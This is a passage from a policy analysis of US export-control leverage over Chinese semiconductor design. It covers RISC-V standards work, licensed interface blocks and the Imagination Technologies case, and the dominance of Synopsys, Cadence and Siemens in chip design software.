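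Opponents also argue that the rule would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. ITIF expects that companies shut out of the joint work would have to design expensive chips for two versions of the instruction set, an American one and the global one used everywhere else. CSET thinks start-ups might move abroad, while larger companies might return to proprietary instruction sets and lose influence over the standard. RISC-V International warned of incompatible products and closed markets. Jack Kang, a vice-president at SiFive, compared the proposal to a ban on working on the internet. RISC-V International and SiFive have an interest in the outcome, but the policy institutes reached similar conclusions.

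The opponents' forecasts are hard to test, because nobody has tried such a rule on RISC-V. The closest precedent is the 2019 Huawei listing, where BIS itself decided that it had gone too far. Chinese engineers can now lead standards work, as the Shanghai team did, so a withdrawal of American engineers would slow Chinese companies less than it would have ten years ago, when the standard had few other contributors.

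Warner's proposal would also be difficult to apply because deemed-export rules cover only controlled technology. They would not cover a contribution once it is public, and BIS has exempted much of what companies release during standards work. BIS would have to narrow that exemption for RISC-V. American members might then press for Huawei and Phytium to leave the board. Their departure would change who governs RISC-V, but both companies could still use every specification.

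Restricting fast commercial cores has the firmest legal basis and would withhold designs that take years to develop. How much it would delay a Chinese company depends on what Chinese suppliers can offer instead. *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech would be hard* (The China Project, 2023) quoted analysts who doubted that Washington could enforce any restriction. At the time, Chinese suppliers mainly sold designs for small and medium processors, but they have since moved up to server processors.

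CSET recommended supporting American RISC-V companies and their standards work instead of restricting them. It thought RISC-V did not yet threaten the export controls, because these cover AI chips, which mostly use in-house instruction sets. It expected this to change if BIS kept its performance limits fixed while ordinary CPUs got faster. Some CPUs would then need a licence, and Chinese companies could use RISC-V to design their own.

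### Servers in 2026

RISC-V had long succeeded in small controllers, where one company often writes all the software. But a data centre operator needs to install the same operating system on machines from different suppliers. In late 2024 RISC-V International ratified RVA23, a profile that lists the extensions, including vector arithmetic and support for virtual machines, that a processor must have to run standard software. NVIDIA said it would not have considered bringing its CUDA software to RISC-V without this profile.

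RVA23 covers only the processor core. A server also has to start up, find its network cards, report faults and let an administrator control it remotely. 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, a Chinese industry analysis, explains that two chips could both comply with RVA23 and still need different versions of Linux, because their makers had handled these functions differently. The server platform specification, which RISC-V International released in June 2026, sets common rules for these functions and is meant to let one unmodified Linux image run on any compliant server.

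In October the Chinese start-up SpacemiT and the XiangShan team presented the V100, which they describe as the first general-purpose chip to meet the full set of server specifications. Development took about three years, according to *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (冀, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Daily. SpacemiT's founder, Chen Zhijian, says the company developed the key circuit blocks itself. The newspaper reports that customers can put the chip into existing data centres without a custom operating system. Compatibility is weak evidence of speed, though, and large customers will want to compare the V100 with current x86 and Arm servers.

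Alibaba's XuanTie line is the best-known Chinese family of RISC-V cores. Alibaba says more than six billion XuanTie chips have shipped, most of them presumably small controllers. Its fastest core, the C950, runs at up to 3.2 GHz, can decode eight instructions at once and keeps more than 1,000 in progress. It scored above 70 on SPECint2006, a test of ordinary computing speed. The test's publisher retired it in 2018, so the score is hard to compare with those of current server processors. The C950 is still far more capable than a controller, and Alibaba could supply it to Chinese companies if the United States restricted SiFive's cores.

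The Chinese government supports this work. Its five-year plan for electronics manufacturing, which runs to 2030, includes research on RISC-V and its industrial use. The industry ministry also promised in 2026 to speed up the development of the RISC-V industry. *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (Zhang, 2026) cites estimates by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Chinese sales of RISC-V main control chips rose from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion in 2025.

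American companies still work with Chinese companies on RISC-V. According to 快科技, the technical head of the American company MIPS said it was working closely with Chinese companies on RISC-V standards. MIPS, whose own instruction set Loongson once used, now sells RISC-V cores. Qi Xiaoning, an Alibaba vice-president, said in July that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were working as "one unified ecosystem" (Shen, 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*).

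### One in four processors?

Ni Guangnan, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, said in 2026 that RISC-V had reached 25 percent of the world processor market, which Securities Daily explained as one processor in four. The figure dates from October 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V set to announce 25% market penetration* (2025) reported that RISC-V International was about to announce it, based on research by the SHD Group, a Californian consultancy. Williams, in *Meta and Qualcomm push RISC-V market share towards 25%*, noted at the time that it was unclear whether the figure covered all microprocessors or only markets where RISC-V was already well established.

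According to RISC-V International's *Behind The Scenes of SHD Group's 2026 RISC-V Market Forecast* (2026), SHD Group's analysts list almost 60 kinds of product, such as PCs and robots, estimate which chips each one contains, and then ask which of those chips use a RISC-V core. The share that does is the "penetration rate", which the consultancy put at 2.5 percent in 2021 and expects to reach 33.7 percent in 2031.

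The 25 percent figure seems to include any chip that contains a RISC-V core, whatever the core does. An NVIDIA GPU qualifies because its small controllers use RISC-V, although customers write their programs for NVIDIA's own instruction set. A phone chip that runs its apps on Arm cores could qualify because of a RISC-V security controller, and Arm could count the same chip as its own.

The consultancy expects chips with RISC-V cores to bring in $318 billion in 2031, but sales of the cores to bring in only about $1.9 billion, or 0.6 percent of that amount. The $1.9 billion understates RISC-V's importance because many companies design their own cores or use free ones, but most of the $318 billion is for other parts of the chips.

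This forecast is easy to confuse with Omdia's separate forecast of 25 percent for 2030. Shipment figures are also inconsistent. TechHQ, citing RISC-V International, reported that shipments had exceeded 10 billion chips in 2022, half of them from China, while 快科技 presented the same total as a new milestone in October 2026. None of these numbers measures how many phones, PCs or servers run their main software on RISC-V, which an official would need to know to judge whether Chinese companies could do without Arm and x86.

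### What Chinese developers say they lack

At the Shenzhen summit where SpacemiT presented the V100, Chinese developers openly acknowledged incompatible extensions, immature software and a lack of foundry capacity.

Because companies are free to add their own commands, their extensions can conflict. If one company uses a reserved bit pattern to multiply two small tables of numbers and another uses the same pattern to compress data, a program written for the first company's chip will fail on the second company's, although both chips comply with the standard. Official extensions can also cause incompatibility if a company builds them before they are final. Several XuanTie cores used a draft of the vector extension that was incompatible with the final version, so programmers had to support both. Meng Jianyi, the chief scientist of Alibaba's research academy, calls the current fragmentation temporary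 and expects common platform rules to reduce it slowly.

Even after a high-end processor is finished, adapting software and optimising the system can take more than a year, according to Rong Zhicheng, a co-founder of the processor company RiVAI. He adds that a server's speed depends as much on the connections between cores and on the memory system as on a single core, and that better design software cannot quickly replace the experience this requires. An open specification doesn't supply that experience either.

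Foundry capacity was the most urgent problem. Some companies at the summit had orders for 60,000 units but had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000. According to Securities Daily, foundries give priority to their largest customers, so small design companies have to wait. RISC-V's free instruction set cannot shorten the wait, because a RISC-V chip needs as much foundry capacity as an Arm chip of the same size.

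These problems affect some products more than others. 钛媒体 expects RISC-V to replace Arm and x86 selectively, starting with products where cost, custom functions or independence from foreign suppliers matter most, such as wearable devices, industrial controllers and servers for running AI models. Flagship phones and traditional company servers will take longer to switch because they depend on decades of existing programs.

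### RISC-V inside AI accelerators

Asanović, now the chief architect of RISC-V International, wrote in its annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. He is not a neutral observer, but there are plausible engineering reasons for this choice. An accelerator needs processors to fetch data, start calculations and handle whatever the specialised circuits can't do. A company that uses RISC-V for these processors gets compilers and debugging tools for free and can add its own instructions for the specialised circuits.

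In chips from the Canadian company Tenstorrent, for example, each of the many computing units contains five small RISC-V processors. Two of them move data in and out of the unit. The other three send commands to a separate engine, which unpacks the data, does the matrix arithmetic and packs up the results. Nearly all of the multiplication takes place in this engine, which uses Tenstorrent's own commands. If such a company lost access to RISC-V, it could design its own small controller, as NVIDIA did before switching to RISC-V.

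RISC-V is also becoming an option for the host processor. SiFive is adopting NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's fast connection between processors, so that a RISC-V CPU can exchange data directly with NVIDIA's GPUs. 钛媒体 notes that operating systems and software for managing large clusters still need work before data centres can use this combination on a large scale.

The planned matrix instructions could matter more for AI. Today each company that adds a matrix engine to a RISC-V chip invents its own instructions. RISC-V International is developing three versions of a standard set. The simplest stores matrices in the processor's existing vector registers, which saves space on small chips. Another multiplies every element of one vector by every element of a second and adds the products to totals in dedicated storage. The most ambitious gives matrices their own registers and more operations. It can work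 without the vector extension, so designers could use it in large accelerators.

If companies adopt these standards, the instruction set will define part of the AI arithmetic itself, which Arm and x86 do not do in today's GPU servers. Programmers could then write a fast matrix routine once and use it on chips from several suppliers. This would especially help smaller Chinese chip companies, each of which now has to persuade developers to support its own software instead of NVIDIA's. American engineers could make the standards better or worse for their own companies by helping to develop them, but they could not keep Chinese companies from using them. The performance of a Chinese accelerator would still depend on its matrix circuits, its memory and the foundry that makes it.

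## Do other licensed circuit blocks give more leverage than the instruction set?

A company that invents its own instructions for an AI accelerator still has to move data in and out of the chip. The circuits that do this are among the hardest to design and aren't part of any instruction set, so most companies license them.

### The blocks around the arithmetic

A serial link carries data between an accelerator and other chips. A circuit at one end combines many slow parallel signals into one very fast stream, and a matching circuit at the other end splits it back into parallel signals. Engineers call this pair a SerDes, for serialiser and deserialiser. Standards such as PCI Express, which connects accelerators to host processors, define the format of the data.

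Links in new data-centre chips can carry 224 billion bits a second over a single pair of wires. The transmitter uses four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits and lasts about 9 picoseconds. Over a long path, the signal can lose 99 percent of its voltage, and each symbol smears into the next. The receiver must still tell the four levels apart. It must also work out from the data when each symbol starts, because no separate wire carries the clock.

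This is analogue design, in which the exact voltage matters at every moment. Software can generate most of a digital circuit from a written description, but an analogue engineer chooses the size and position of many transistors by hand. A neighbouring wire, a change in temperature or a tiny difference between two supposedly identical transistors can ruin the result. Simulation misses some of these faults, so suppliers have a foundry make test chips, then measure the chips and revise the circuit, and each round takes months.

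High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a different kind of interface. Under the HBM4 standard, each stack of memory chips has 2,048 data wires carrying 8 billion bits a second each, or about 2 trillion bytes a second in total (2,048 × 8 billion ÷ 8). A digital controller schedules data fetches. An analogue part, the physical layer, drives the wires and synchronizes their signals. Each wire is much slower than a serial link, but thousands of them have to work at once beside a hot processor.

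Die-to-die links connect pieces of silicon inside one package, such as Jalapeño's compute and input-output dies. The wires are very short, so the circuits can be simpler and use less power per bit.

The remaining blocks are less visible. A memory compiler is a program that generates the layout for an on-chip memory of the size an engineer specifies, such as 4,096 words of 64 bits. A standard-cell library contains ready-drawn logic gates in many sizes. Design software assembles the digital part of the chip from these gates, so it can't do this without a library for the chosen manufacturing process.

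### Why a layout for TSMC is useless at SMIC

Suppliers deliver a soft core as code in a hardware description language, which the customer's software can turn into gates for any foundry that has a standard-cell library. A hard core is a finished layout that gives the exact shapes on every layer for one manufacturing process. Processors and memory controllers are usually soft, while fast serial links, the physical layer of a memory interface, compiled memories and standard cells are hard.

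Suppose a Chinese company owns a memory interface laid out for TSMC's 7-nanometre process and wants SMIC to make its next chip. SMIC also calls its process 7-nanometre, but the name doesn't fix any dimension. If the layout has wires 40 nanometres apart on a layer where SMIC requires 44 (illustrative figures), SMIC's automatic checks will reject it. Each layer has its own rules and transistors come in fixed sizes, so stretching the whole layout by 10 percent would not help. Even a layout that passed the checks would probably fail in use, because SMIC's transistors switch at slightly different speeds and the interface depends on precise timing.

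The company therefore has to redesign the interface using SMIC's process design kit and test it in silicon. It can reuse the controller and what its engineers have learned, but little of the layout. An American supplier would have difficulty helping, because it would have to exchange technical data with SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

Restricting hard cores therefore reinforces restrictions on foundries. A Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC can also no longer use the hard cores it licensed for TSMC's processes. The instruction set, by contrast, is the same at every foundry.

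### Who sells the blocks

*Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high* (Esteve, 2025) reports that companies spent $8.5 billion on licensed circuit blocks in 2024, 20 percent more than the year before. Arm took 44 percent of this, mostly for processors. Synopsys took 23 percent, and Cadence and Alphawave, a specialist in serial links, brought the top four's share to 75 percent. Synopsys led in licence fees alone, which exclude royalties, with 32 percent to Arm's 30 percent.

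The companies that rank behind Arm earn most of their block-licensing revenue from the interfaces that AI servers need. *Design IP Sales Grew 20.2% in 2022 after 19.4% in 2021* (Esteve 2023) reports that wired interfaces grew from 18 percent of the market in 2017 to 25 percent in 2022. Alphawave, an interface company founded in 2017, had more than $270 million in revenue in 2024, and Qualcomm has since bought it.

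These shares overstate how much the largest chip companies depend on suppliers. NVIDIA and Broadcom design their own serial links, and OpenAI could rely on Broadcom's. A start-up without such a partner usually has to license its serial links.

SemiAnalysis' *EDA Market Primer* estimates that design-software companies sell more than $3 billion of circuit blocks a year. Because Synopsys and Cadence sell both software and blocks, BIS could cut off a customer's design software and many of its interface blocks by writing to these two American companies. The customer might find another supplier for one, but it would have to replace both at once.

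China's largest supplier of licensed circuit blocks is VeriSilicon, in Shanghai, with between 1 and 2 percent of the world market. It licenses graphics, video and AI processors and also designs whole chips for customers. It acquired its graphics line by buying Vivante, a Californian company, in 2016. In 2021 it was distributing a foreign company's designs, Alphawave's, in China for the fastest serial links. VeriSilicon is therefore a plausible substitute supplier for many processor blocks, but its use of Alphawave's designs suggests that it was behind in fast links at the time.

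Innosilicon, another Chinese company, specialises in interfaces. In October 2020 it announced that it had designed and tested a chip on N+1, an early version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, with blocks developed in China. We can't judge from a company's announcement how fast or reliable those blocks were. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator is better evidence. SMIC makes it and its HBM interfaces work, so at least one Chinese team can design them for SMIC's process. But Huawei sells accelerators itself and has little reason to license its interfaces to competitors, so smaller Chinese companies have to wait for Innosilicon, VeriSilicon and others to catch up.

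### Imagination Technologies

Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses GPU designs, was at the center of a long dispute over whether its Chinese-backed owner was moving its technology to China. Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive, told Parliament that only a few teams in the world could do this kind of work and that GPUs had become programmable enough to run AI (Foreign Affairs Committee, *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK*, 2020).

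Apple used Imagination's GPUs in its mobile devices for more than a decade. Imagination's share price collapsed in 2017 when Apple announced that it would switch to its own designs. Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm, bought Imagination later that year for £550 million (Ingham 2026, *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future*). Datenna (2022), a Dutch firm that traces Chinese ownership, found that 99 percent of Canyon Bridge's capital came from a subsidiary of a Chinese state investment company. That investment company's largest shareholder is China Reform, which the Chinese government owns.

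The US government blocked Canyon Bridge from buying Lattice, an American chipmaker, in September 2017. Canyon Bridge then moved its headquarters to the Cayman Islands, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Imagination under UK government scrutiny*. Its takeover of Imagination did not need American approval because Imagination sold MIPS, its American processor business, to a Californian investor. The British government allowed the takeover.

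In April 2020 China Reform tried to put four directors on Imagination's board, and the security agency GCHQ followed the matter, as ITPro reported in *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover*. The British government stepped in and the plan failed. Ron Black, the chief executive, had resigned in protest. The board let him withdraw his resignation and then dismissed him. In May 2026 he told a committee of the UK Parliament that China Reform's representatives had earlier asked him, at a teahouse in Beijing, to transfer the British engineers' knowledge to Chinese engineers and then lay off the British ones. He said he refused.

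A tribunal decided that Black's whistleblowing was the main reason for his dismissal. In its *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons* (2026), it also found that the chairman had gone along with the other directors partly because of pressure from China Reform. It reduced Black's compensation by 20 percent for his own conduct, and he received about $2 million. The judgment supports Black's account of the pressure, but it doesn't establish that any technology left the company, because under British law a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that something is wrong.

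The evidence for a transfer comes mainly from one unnamed former employee, who spoke to the research group UK-China Transparency. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* reports that from 2020 Imagination allegedly sold architecture licences for its GPUs to the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon. The former employee said that Imagination provided the usual files and documentation, and that its senior architects also explained to these customers why they had designed the circuits as they did. Imagination also wrote new documents for them about its internal specifications and methods for checking a design. It had previously shared its architects' knowledge in this way only with Apple, its biggest customer.

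Imagination denied transferring its proprietary know-how. It said that architecture licences are normal in the industry and that customers need training to design chips with its technology. It also said that teaching customers to do without it would make no commercial sense. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary company but weaker for one whose owner may have aims besides profit. In both accounts, Imagination worked closely with Chinese customers, but the accounts differ on how much its engineers explained.

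It is also uncertain how much of Imagination's technology the customers used. Innosilicon acknowledges that its GPUs contain some, but Moore Threads and Biren say their architectures are their own. In *Imagination's Chinese partners now running DeepSeek*, Jon Peddie Research says it believes Moore Threads works with Imagination, but Imagination does not name all its Chinese customers.

Imagination's revenue fell by 39.7 percent to $65.1 million in 2025, and Ingham reports that about 18 percent of it came from China. The company lacked the cash to meet the terms of a loan, and Canyon Bridge provided $37 million in 2026. On these figures, a British ban on sales to China would cost Imagination about $12 million a year but would not change who owns or funds the company.

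### What the export rules cover

No US classification covers circuit blocks as a group. Officials classify a block by the product it helps to make, and the most important entries are these:

| ECCN | What it covers | Example of a block |
|---|---|---|
| 3E001 | Technology for making controlled electronics, including the most powerful AI chips | The arithmetic units of a restricted accelerator |
| 3E002 | Technology for fast processor cores | Arm's Neoverse V cores |
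| 3E991 | Technology for less sensitive electronics | Many ordinary interface blocks |

The first entry covers less than it appears to. US rules generally control only technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the restricted performance. Since October 2023, the threshold for AI chips has depended on arithmetic speed and chip area, and no longer on link speed. A serial link that is also used in network switches adds nothing to the measured performance, so its supplier can probably argue that 3E001 does not apply. BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory stacks in December 2024, but the memory interface on the accelerator is a separate product.

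A block classified under 3E991 can usually go to China without a licence, unless the customer is on the Entity List or the supplier knows it will be put to a forbidden use. One such use is developing or producing chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. That restriction would almost certainly cover an American memory interface laid out for SMIC's 7-nanometre line. So BIS already controls the hard cores that Chinese AI developers most need from American suppliers, based on the factory where the chips will be made rather than the block's own classification.

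Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer, told the same committee of the UK Parliament that British controls, unlike American ones, generally do not follow an item abroad or cover deemed exports. Black described how a company could exploit this by licensing a GPU design for consumer electronics, which needs no permission. A separate firm then sells the customer design services and shows it how to widen the data paths for military use. Each sale may be legal, even though together they provide what the rules were meant to stop.

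Since the Imagination takeover, British ministers have gained the power to block acquisitions of technology as well as of companies, under the National Security and Investment Act. They first used the Act to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could block a GPU licence in the same way if they learn of it before the licensor's engineers have passed on their know-how.

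### Once the block has arrived

BIS put Moore Threads and Biren on the Entity List in October 2023. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to them, and that rule could cover designs from Imagination, a British company. According to Tom's Hardware, Imagination could no longer supply the two companies, and they would probably have to develop new generations on their own.

Moore Threads' revenue rose by 147 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026). The company had sold shares in Shanghai the previous December. Demand for Chinese accelerators was high because foreign ones were hard to get, so the growth is weak evidence of how good its GPUs are. It does show that the export-control listing did not put the company out of business. If Moore Threads did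 receive what the former employee described, that listing came about three years too late to prevent the transfer.

A hard core loses its value sooner. A company can reuse it in any number of chips on the same process, but the next process needs a new layout. The next memory standard does too, because an interface built for the 1,024 wires of an HBM3 stack cannot make full use of HBM4's 2,048. Some suppliers give the designer only an outline with the block's size, connections and timing, and the foundry inserts the real layout at tape-out. If supply is cut off before then, the chip will lack that block.

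The simple model of delay separates these cases. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the company holds at the cut-off | Replacement time (years) | Useful life (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU soft core, with readable code and training | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPU soft core, encrypted and without training | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| HBM interface for TSMC, with access to TSMC | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| HBM interface for TSMC, after a forced move to SMIC | 3 | 0 | 3 |

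Suppliers often encrypt soft cores so that a customer's design software can process the code but engineers cannot read or change it. The first two rows differ because engineers who have readable code and an explanation of it can keep improving the design themselves.

Interface blocks therefore give a government more leverage than the instruction set over a small company that has to move to a Chinese foundry, but much less over Huawei. This leverage may not last, because once a Chinese supplier has a reliable HBM interface for SMIC's process, it can license the same files to every designer that uses SMIC. Replacing the interface then takes each designer only the few months needed to fit the new block into a chip.

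## Why is chip design software hard to do without?

A company can reuse a memory interface in one chip after another, but it needs electronic design automation (EDA) software for every new design and for most corrections to an old one. For example, engineers use EDA software to design the basic circuit of an AI accelerator, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip contains a huge number of copies of this circuit. A version for four-bit numbers (0 to 15) with a 16-bit total needs about 1,200 transistors in a plain textbook arrangement.

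### One small circuit through the design flow

An engineer first describes the circuit in a hardware description language, usually SystemVerilog:

```
always_ff @(posedge clock)
  if (reset) total <= 0;
  else       total <= total + a * b;
```

On every tick of the clock, the circuit either sets the total to zero or adds the product of a and b to it. Engineers call this kind of description register-transfer-level (RTL) code. It specifies which values go into the registers, the small memories that hold a value between ticks, but not which logic gates compute those values.

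The next job is to find mistakes. A simulator runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Here the largest possible product is 225 (15 × 15), and a 16-bit total can't exceed 65,535. After 291 of these products the total is 65,475. Adding one more takes the total past the limit, and it wraps round to 164, an error that a test with only 100 additions would miss.

Formal verification software finds such errors by mathematical proof. The engineer states a property, for instance that the total never falls except at a reset. The software either proves the property for every possible sequence of inputs or produces a sequence that violates it, in this case one with 292 additions. The engineer might then require a reset at least every 256 additions. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) explains that this software can't handle very wide arithmetic circuits,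 so engineers use it on selected blocks and simulate the whole chip.

Simulation is slow, so large companies also buy emulators, machines full of reprogrammable chips that imitate the new design. An emulator runs at about 50 million clock ticks a second, about 1,000 times as fast as a simulator. One second of work on a 2.5-gigahertz chip takes about 50 seconds on an emulator and 14 hours in simulation.

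When the team stops finding serious bugs, it freezes the code. Logic synthesis then turns the code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The multiplying circuit becomes 16 AND gates, 28 one-bit adders, 16 flip-flops that store the total, and a few gates for the reset. The software takes each gate from the foundry's standard-cell library, which contains tens of thousands of cells for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Many cells do the same job with different trade-offs. For example, a stronger gate drives a long wire faster but leaks more power. Another program proves that the netlist does the same thing as the code.

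Placement and routing software turns the netlist into a drawing. Engineers first assign regions of the chip to the large blocks and plan the grid that supplies power. The software then gives every gate a position, builds a network that delivers each clock tick to all the flip-flops at almost the same moment, and draws the remaining wires on as many as 19 layers of metal. *OpenLayout* (2026) explains that these steps depend closely on each other. Dividing the chip poorly crowds the gates, which leaves too little room for the wires and makes the signals late.

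Suppose, to use illustrative figures, that the circuit has to run at one billion ticks a second, so each result must be ready within 1,000 picoseconds. The slowest route, through the multiplier and then the adders, takes 960 picoseconds under typical conditions. But some chips come out of the factory slower than others, and heat or low voltage can slow them further. If these effects add 15 percent, the route takes 1,104 picoseconds and the chip gives wrong answers. The software therefore substitutes faster gates until the route takes 980 picoseconds in the slowest case. According to SemiAnalysis, engineers repeat this analysis for five to seven combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature at 28 nanometres, and for 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometres. They also check whether the voltage drops too far when thousands of neighbouring circuits switch at once.

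Two physical checks follow. The design rule check compares every shape in the drawing with the foundry's rules. The layout-versus-schematic check works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the netlist. It would catch, for example, wires for two bits of the total touching by mistake. The team then exports the shapes on every layer as a file, usually in GDSII, a format from 1978, and sends it to the foundry.

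| Stage | Input | Output | Leading products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware description | Specification | RTL code | SystemVerilog (an open standard) |
| Simulation and formal verification | RTL code, tests, properties | Error reports, then frozen code | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium and Jasper |
| Logic synthesis | Frozen code, cell library, timing targets | Netlist | Synopsys Design Compiler |
| Placement and routing | Netlist, cell outlines, wiring rules | Layout | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus |
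| Timing and power analysis | Layout, transistor and wire models | List of slow routes and weak power lines | Synopsys PrimeTime and RedHawk |
| Physical checks | Layout, netlist, foundry's rule files | List of rule violations and wrong connections | Siemens Calibre |
| Tape-out | Corrected layout | GDSII or OASIS file | Export from the layout software |

### Why people can't do this by hand

Engineers once designed chips without software. In the 1960s and 1970s they drew circuits on graph paper, and technicians cut each layer out of red film with knives. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974, which had a few thousand transistors, was one of the last major chips Intel designed this way.

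AMD's MI455X accelerator has 320 billion transistors. An engineer who could draw, place and wire one transistor a minute would need about 2.7 million working years to finish it. Designers copy blocks, but even if 99.9 percent of the chip were copies, the rest would take 2,700 years. The engineer would also have to follow more than 25,000 design rules at 3 nanometres, and moving a wire to satisfy one rule can violate another or make a signal arrive too late. SemiAnalysis dates the end of manual design to the 65-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2006.

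Even with the best software, designing an advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months, and verifying the design takes longer than laying it out. SemiAnalysis estimates 8 to 15 months for verification and 4 to 7 for turning the code into a layout. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in the industry, puts verification's share lower, at about half of project time.

A design mistake that isn't caught before manufacturing is expensive. A set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs about $40 million, and a failed first version costs a total of $50 million to $100 million and delays the chip by 6 to 12 months. Harry Foster, the chief verification scientist at Siemens, reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the same survey, that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips got a working product from their first silicon, down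 from 14.4 percent in 2024. The figure used to be around 30 percent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens has since changed how it recruits participants, so the older results are not fully comparable. Siemens also sells verification software and has an interest in publicising the problem, though Foster warns against blaming any single cause.

The first version of a chip usually fails even when engineers have the leading design software, and companies plan for this. Inferior software would make designing a chip slower and riskier, but not necessarily impossible. If it caused two extra failures, the company would lose another $100 million to $200 million and one to two years, which could make an AI chip obsolete before it reached customers.

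### Sign-off and the link to the foundry

Sign-off is the set of final checks that a design must pass before the foundry makes it. Foundries specify which programs their customers may use for these checks. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all expect a layout to pass in Siemens' Calibre, although Wong and colleagues say that the equivalent products from Synopsys and Cadence are also well established at foundries. Specifying the programs helps a foundry tell whether the design or the manufacturing was at fault when a chip fails, which is difficult if the customer checked the design with a program the foundry has never tested.

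The foundry has to calibrate the software to its process, which takes years. It begins with a rough process design kit (PDK) based entirely on physics simulation, often in Synopsys software. According to Wong and colleagues, version 0.5 then includes measurements from early test chips, version 0.9 covers all the combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, and customers use version 1.0 for products. At each stage, engineers from the foundry and the software companies compare the programs' predictions with the silicon's behavior, then correct the models, the rule files or the programs. Finally, the foundry certifies particular tools for that process.

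The multiplying circuit shows why the measurements matter. Suppose a new company's timing software calculates 980 picoseconds for the slowest route, but its delays are 5 percent too low. The real circuit takes about 1,030 picoseconds and fails. The program's formula may be correct and only its numbers for wire resistance wrong, an error nobody can find by reading the code. The company needs test chips from the foundry and engineers there who will help explain unexpected results.

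Foundries give the large software companies early access for this purpose. According to SemiAnalysis, joint work starts 24 months before production. In September 2025, Synopsys was developing a design flow for TSMC's A14 process alongside the first release of the process's PDK (Synopsys 2025). TSMC planned to start A14 production in 2028. Futurum's *EDA Vendors Race to Align With TSMC’s Angstrom-Era Roadmap at Technology Symposium* reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all announced joint work with TSMC at its 2026 symposium. For Intel's 18A process, early customers had version 0.3 of the kit in September 2022, and version 1.0 came out in July 2024. A software company that received only the final version would have started 22 months behind those customers.

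Many of the algorithms, by contrast, are public. *Physical Design* (2024), a survey of the research, covers published methods for arranging blocks and for finding the shortest network of wires between several points. A good team can program these methods, but it lacks a foundry's help, and the foundry has little reason to provide it. Each additional supplier means more rule files to write and test, so Kleinhans thinks foundries may prefer only a few. A newcomer therefore needs certification to attract customers but has difficulty getting it until it has some.

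Design software is hard to replace even with foundry data, because it contains years of small corrections. Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, was the largest supplier in the late 1980s when it decided to rewrite all its software from scratch. The new version arrived years late in 1992, slow and full of bugs, and Mentor never regained first place. It had plenty of experience and customers but could not quickly reproduce the corrections in its old software. Stewart Randall, a consultant who works with chip companies in China, similarly argues in TechNode (2025) that design software improves when customers run into its faults on real chips, and that laboratory work cannot replace this.

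### Three suppliers

The three largest companies' shares depend on what one counts:

| Company | Share of EDA market in 2024, according to TrendForce | Revenue in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | 31% | $8 billion |
| Cadence | 30% | $5.3 billion |
| Siemens EDA | 13% | $2.2–2.5 billion (estimate) |

The three companies' market shares in TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) add up to 74 percent. SemiAnalysis puts their combined share at more than 85 percent of an $18 billion market. Its count includes licensed circuit blocks, emulators and the sales of Ansys, which Synopsys bought in July 2025. Some of Ansys's engineering simulation software is for products other than chips, so the higher figure overstates the recent increase in concentration.

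A vendor's share of each design step is more informative than its total market share, because a design has to pass through every step. At 7 nanometres and below, Synopsys has about 85 percent of logic synthesis and more than 90 percent of final timing analysis, according to SemiAnalysis. Siemens has the smallest total share of the three vendors, but more than 85 percent of physical checking, although TrendForce cites more than 70 percent for Calibre, its tool for that step. Cadence's Virtuoso has no serious competitor for analogue circuits. In simulation, Synopsys and Cadence are nearly equal, so a customer that lost one could turn to the other. Losing access to any of the three vendors would disrupt most advanced designs at some step.

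The concentration is largely the result of acquisitions. Cadence was formed by a merger in 1988. Synopsys began with logic synthesis and acquired the placement and routing software it lacked by buying Avant! in 2002. Ten years later it bought Magma, a smaller competitor in the same field. By 2022 it had acquired more than 100 companies, business units or technologies, according to Kleinhans. Its $35 billion purchase of Ansys reduced the four largest suppliers to three, according to an interview published by the industry association SEMI.

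Acquisitions suit this industry because the design process has more than 40 steps. A start-up can write a better program for one step but can't offer the rest. A large supplier that buys the start-up can connect the program to its own and sell it to thousands of existing customers. The start-up's owners profit, but the industry loses a company that might have grown into a full competitor.

Contracts make it even harder for competitors to grow. Large customers usually sign multi-year agreements that cover most of a supplier's products at one price, so another company's synthesis program costs extra while the usual one seems free. Changing one program also means repeating every later design step with the new program's output, and engineers who have used the same software for twenty years are reluctant to learn another. SemiAnalysis estimates that suppliers keep more than 95 percent of their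 customers for core products each year.

### What a supplier can take away

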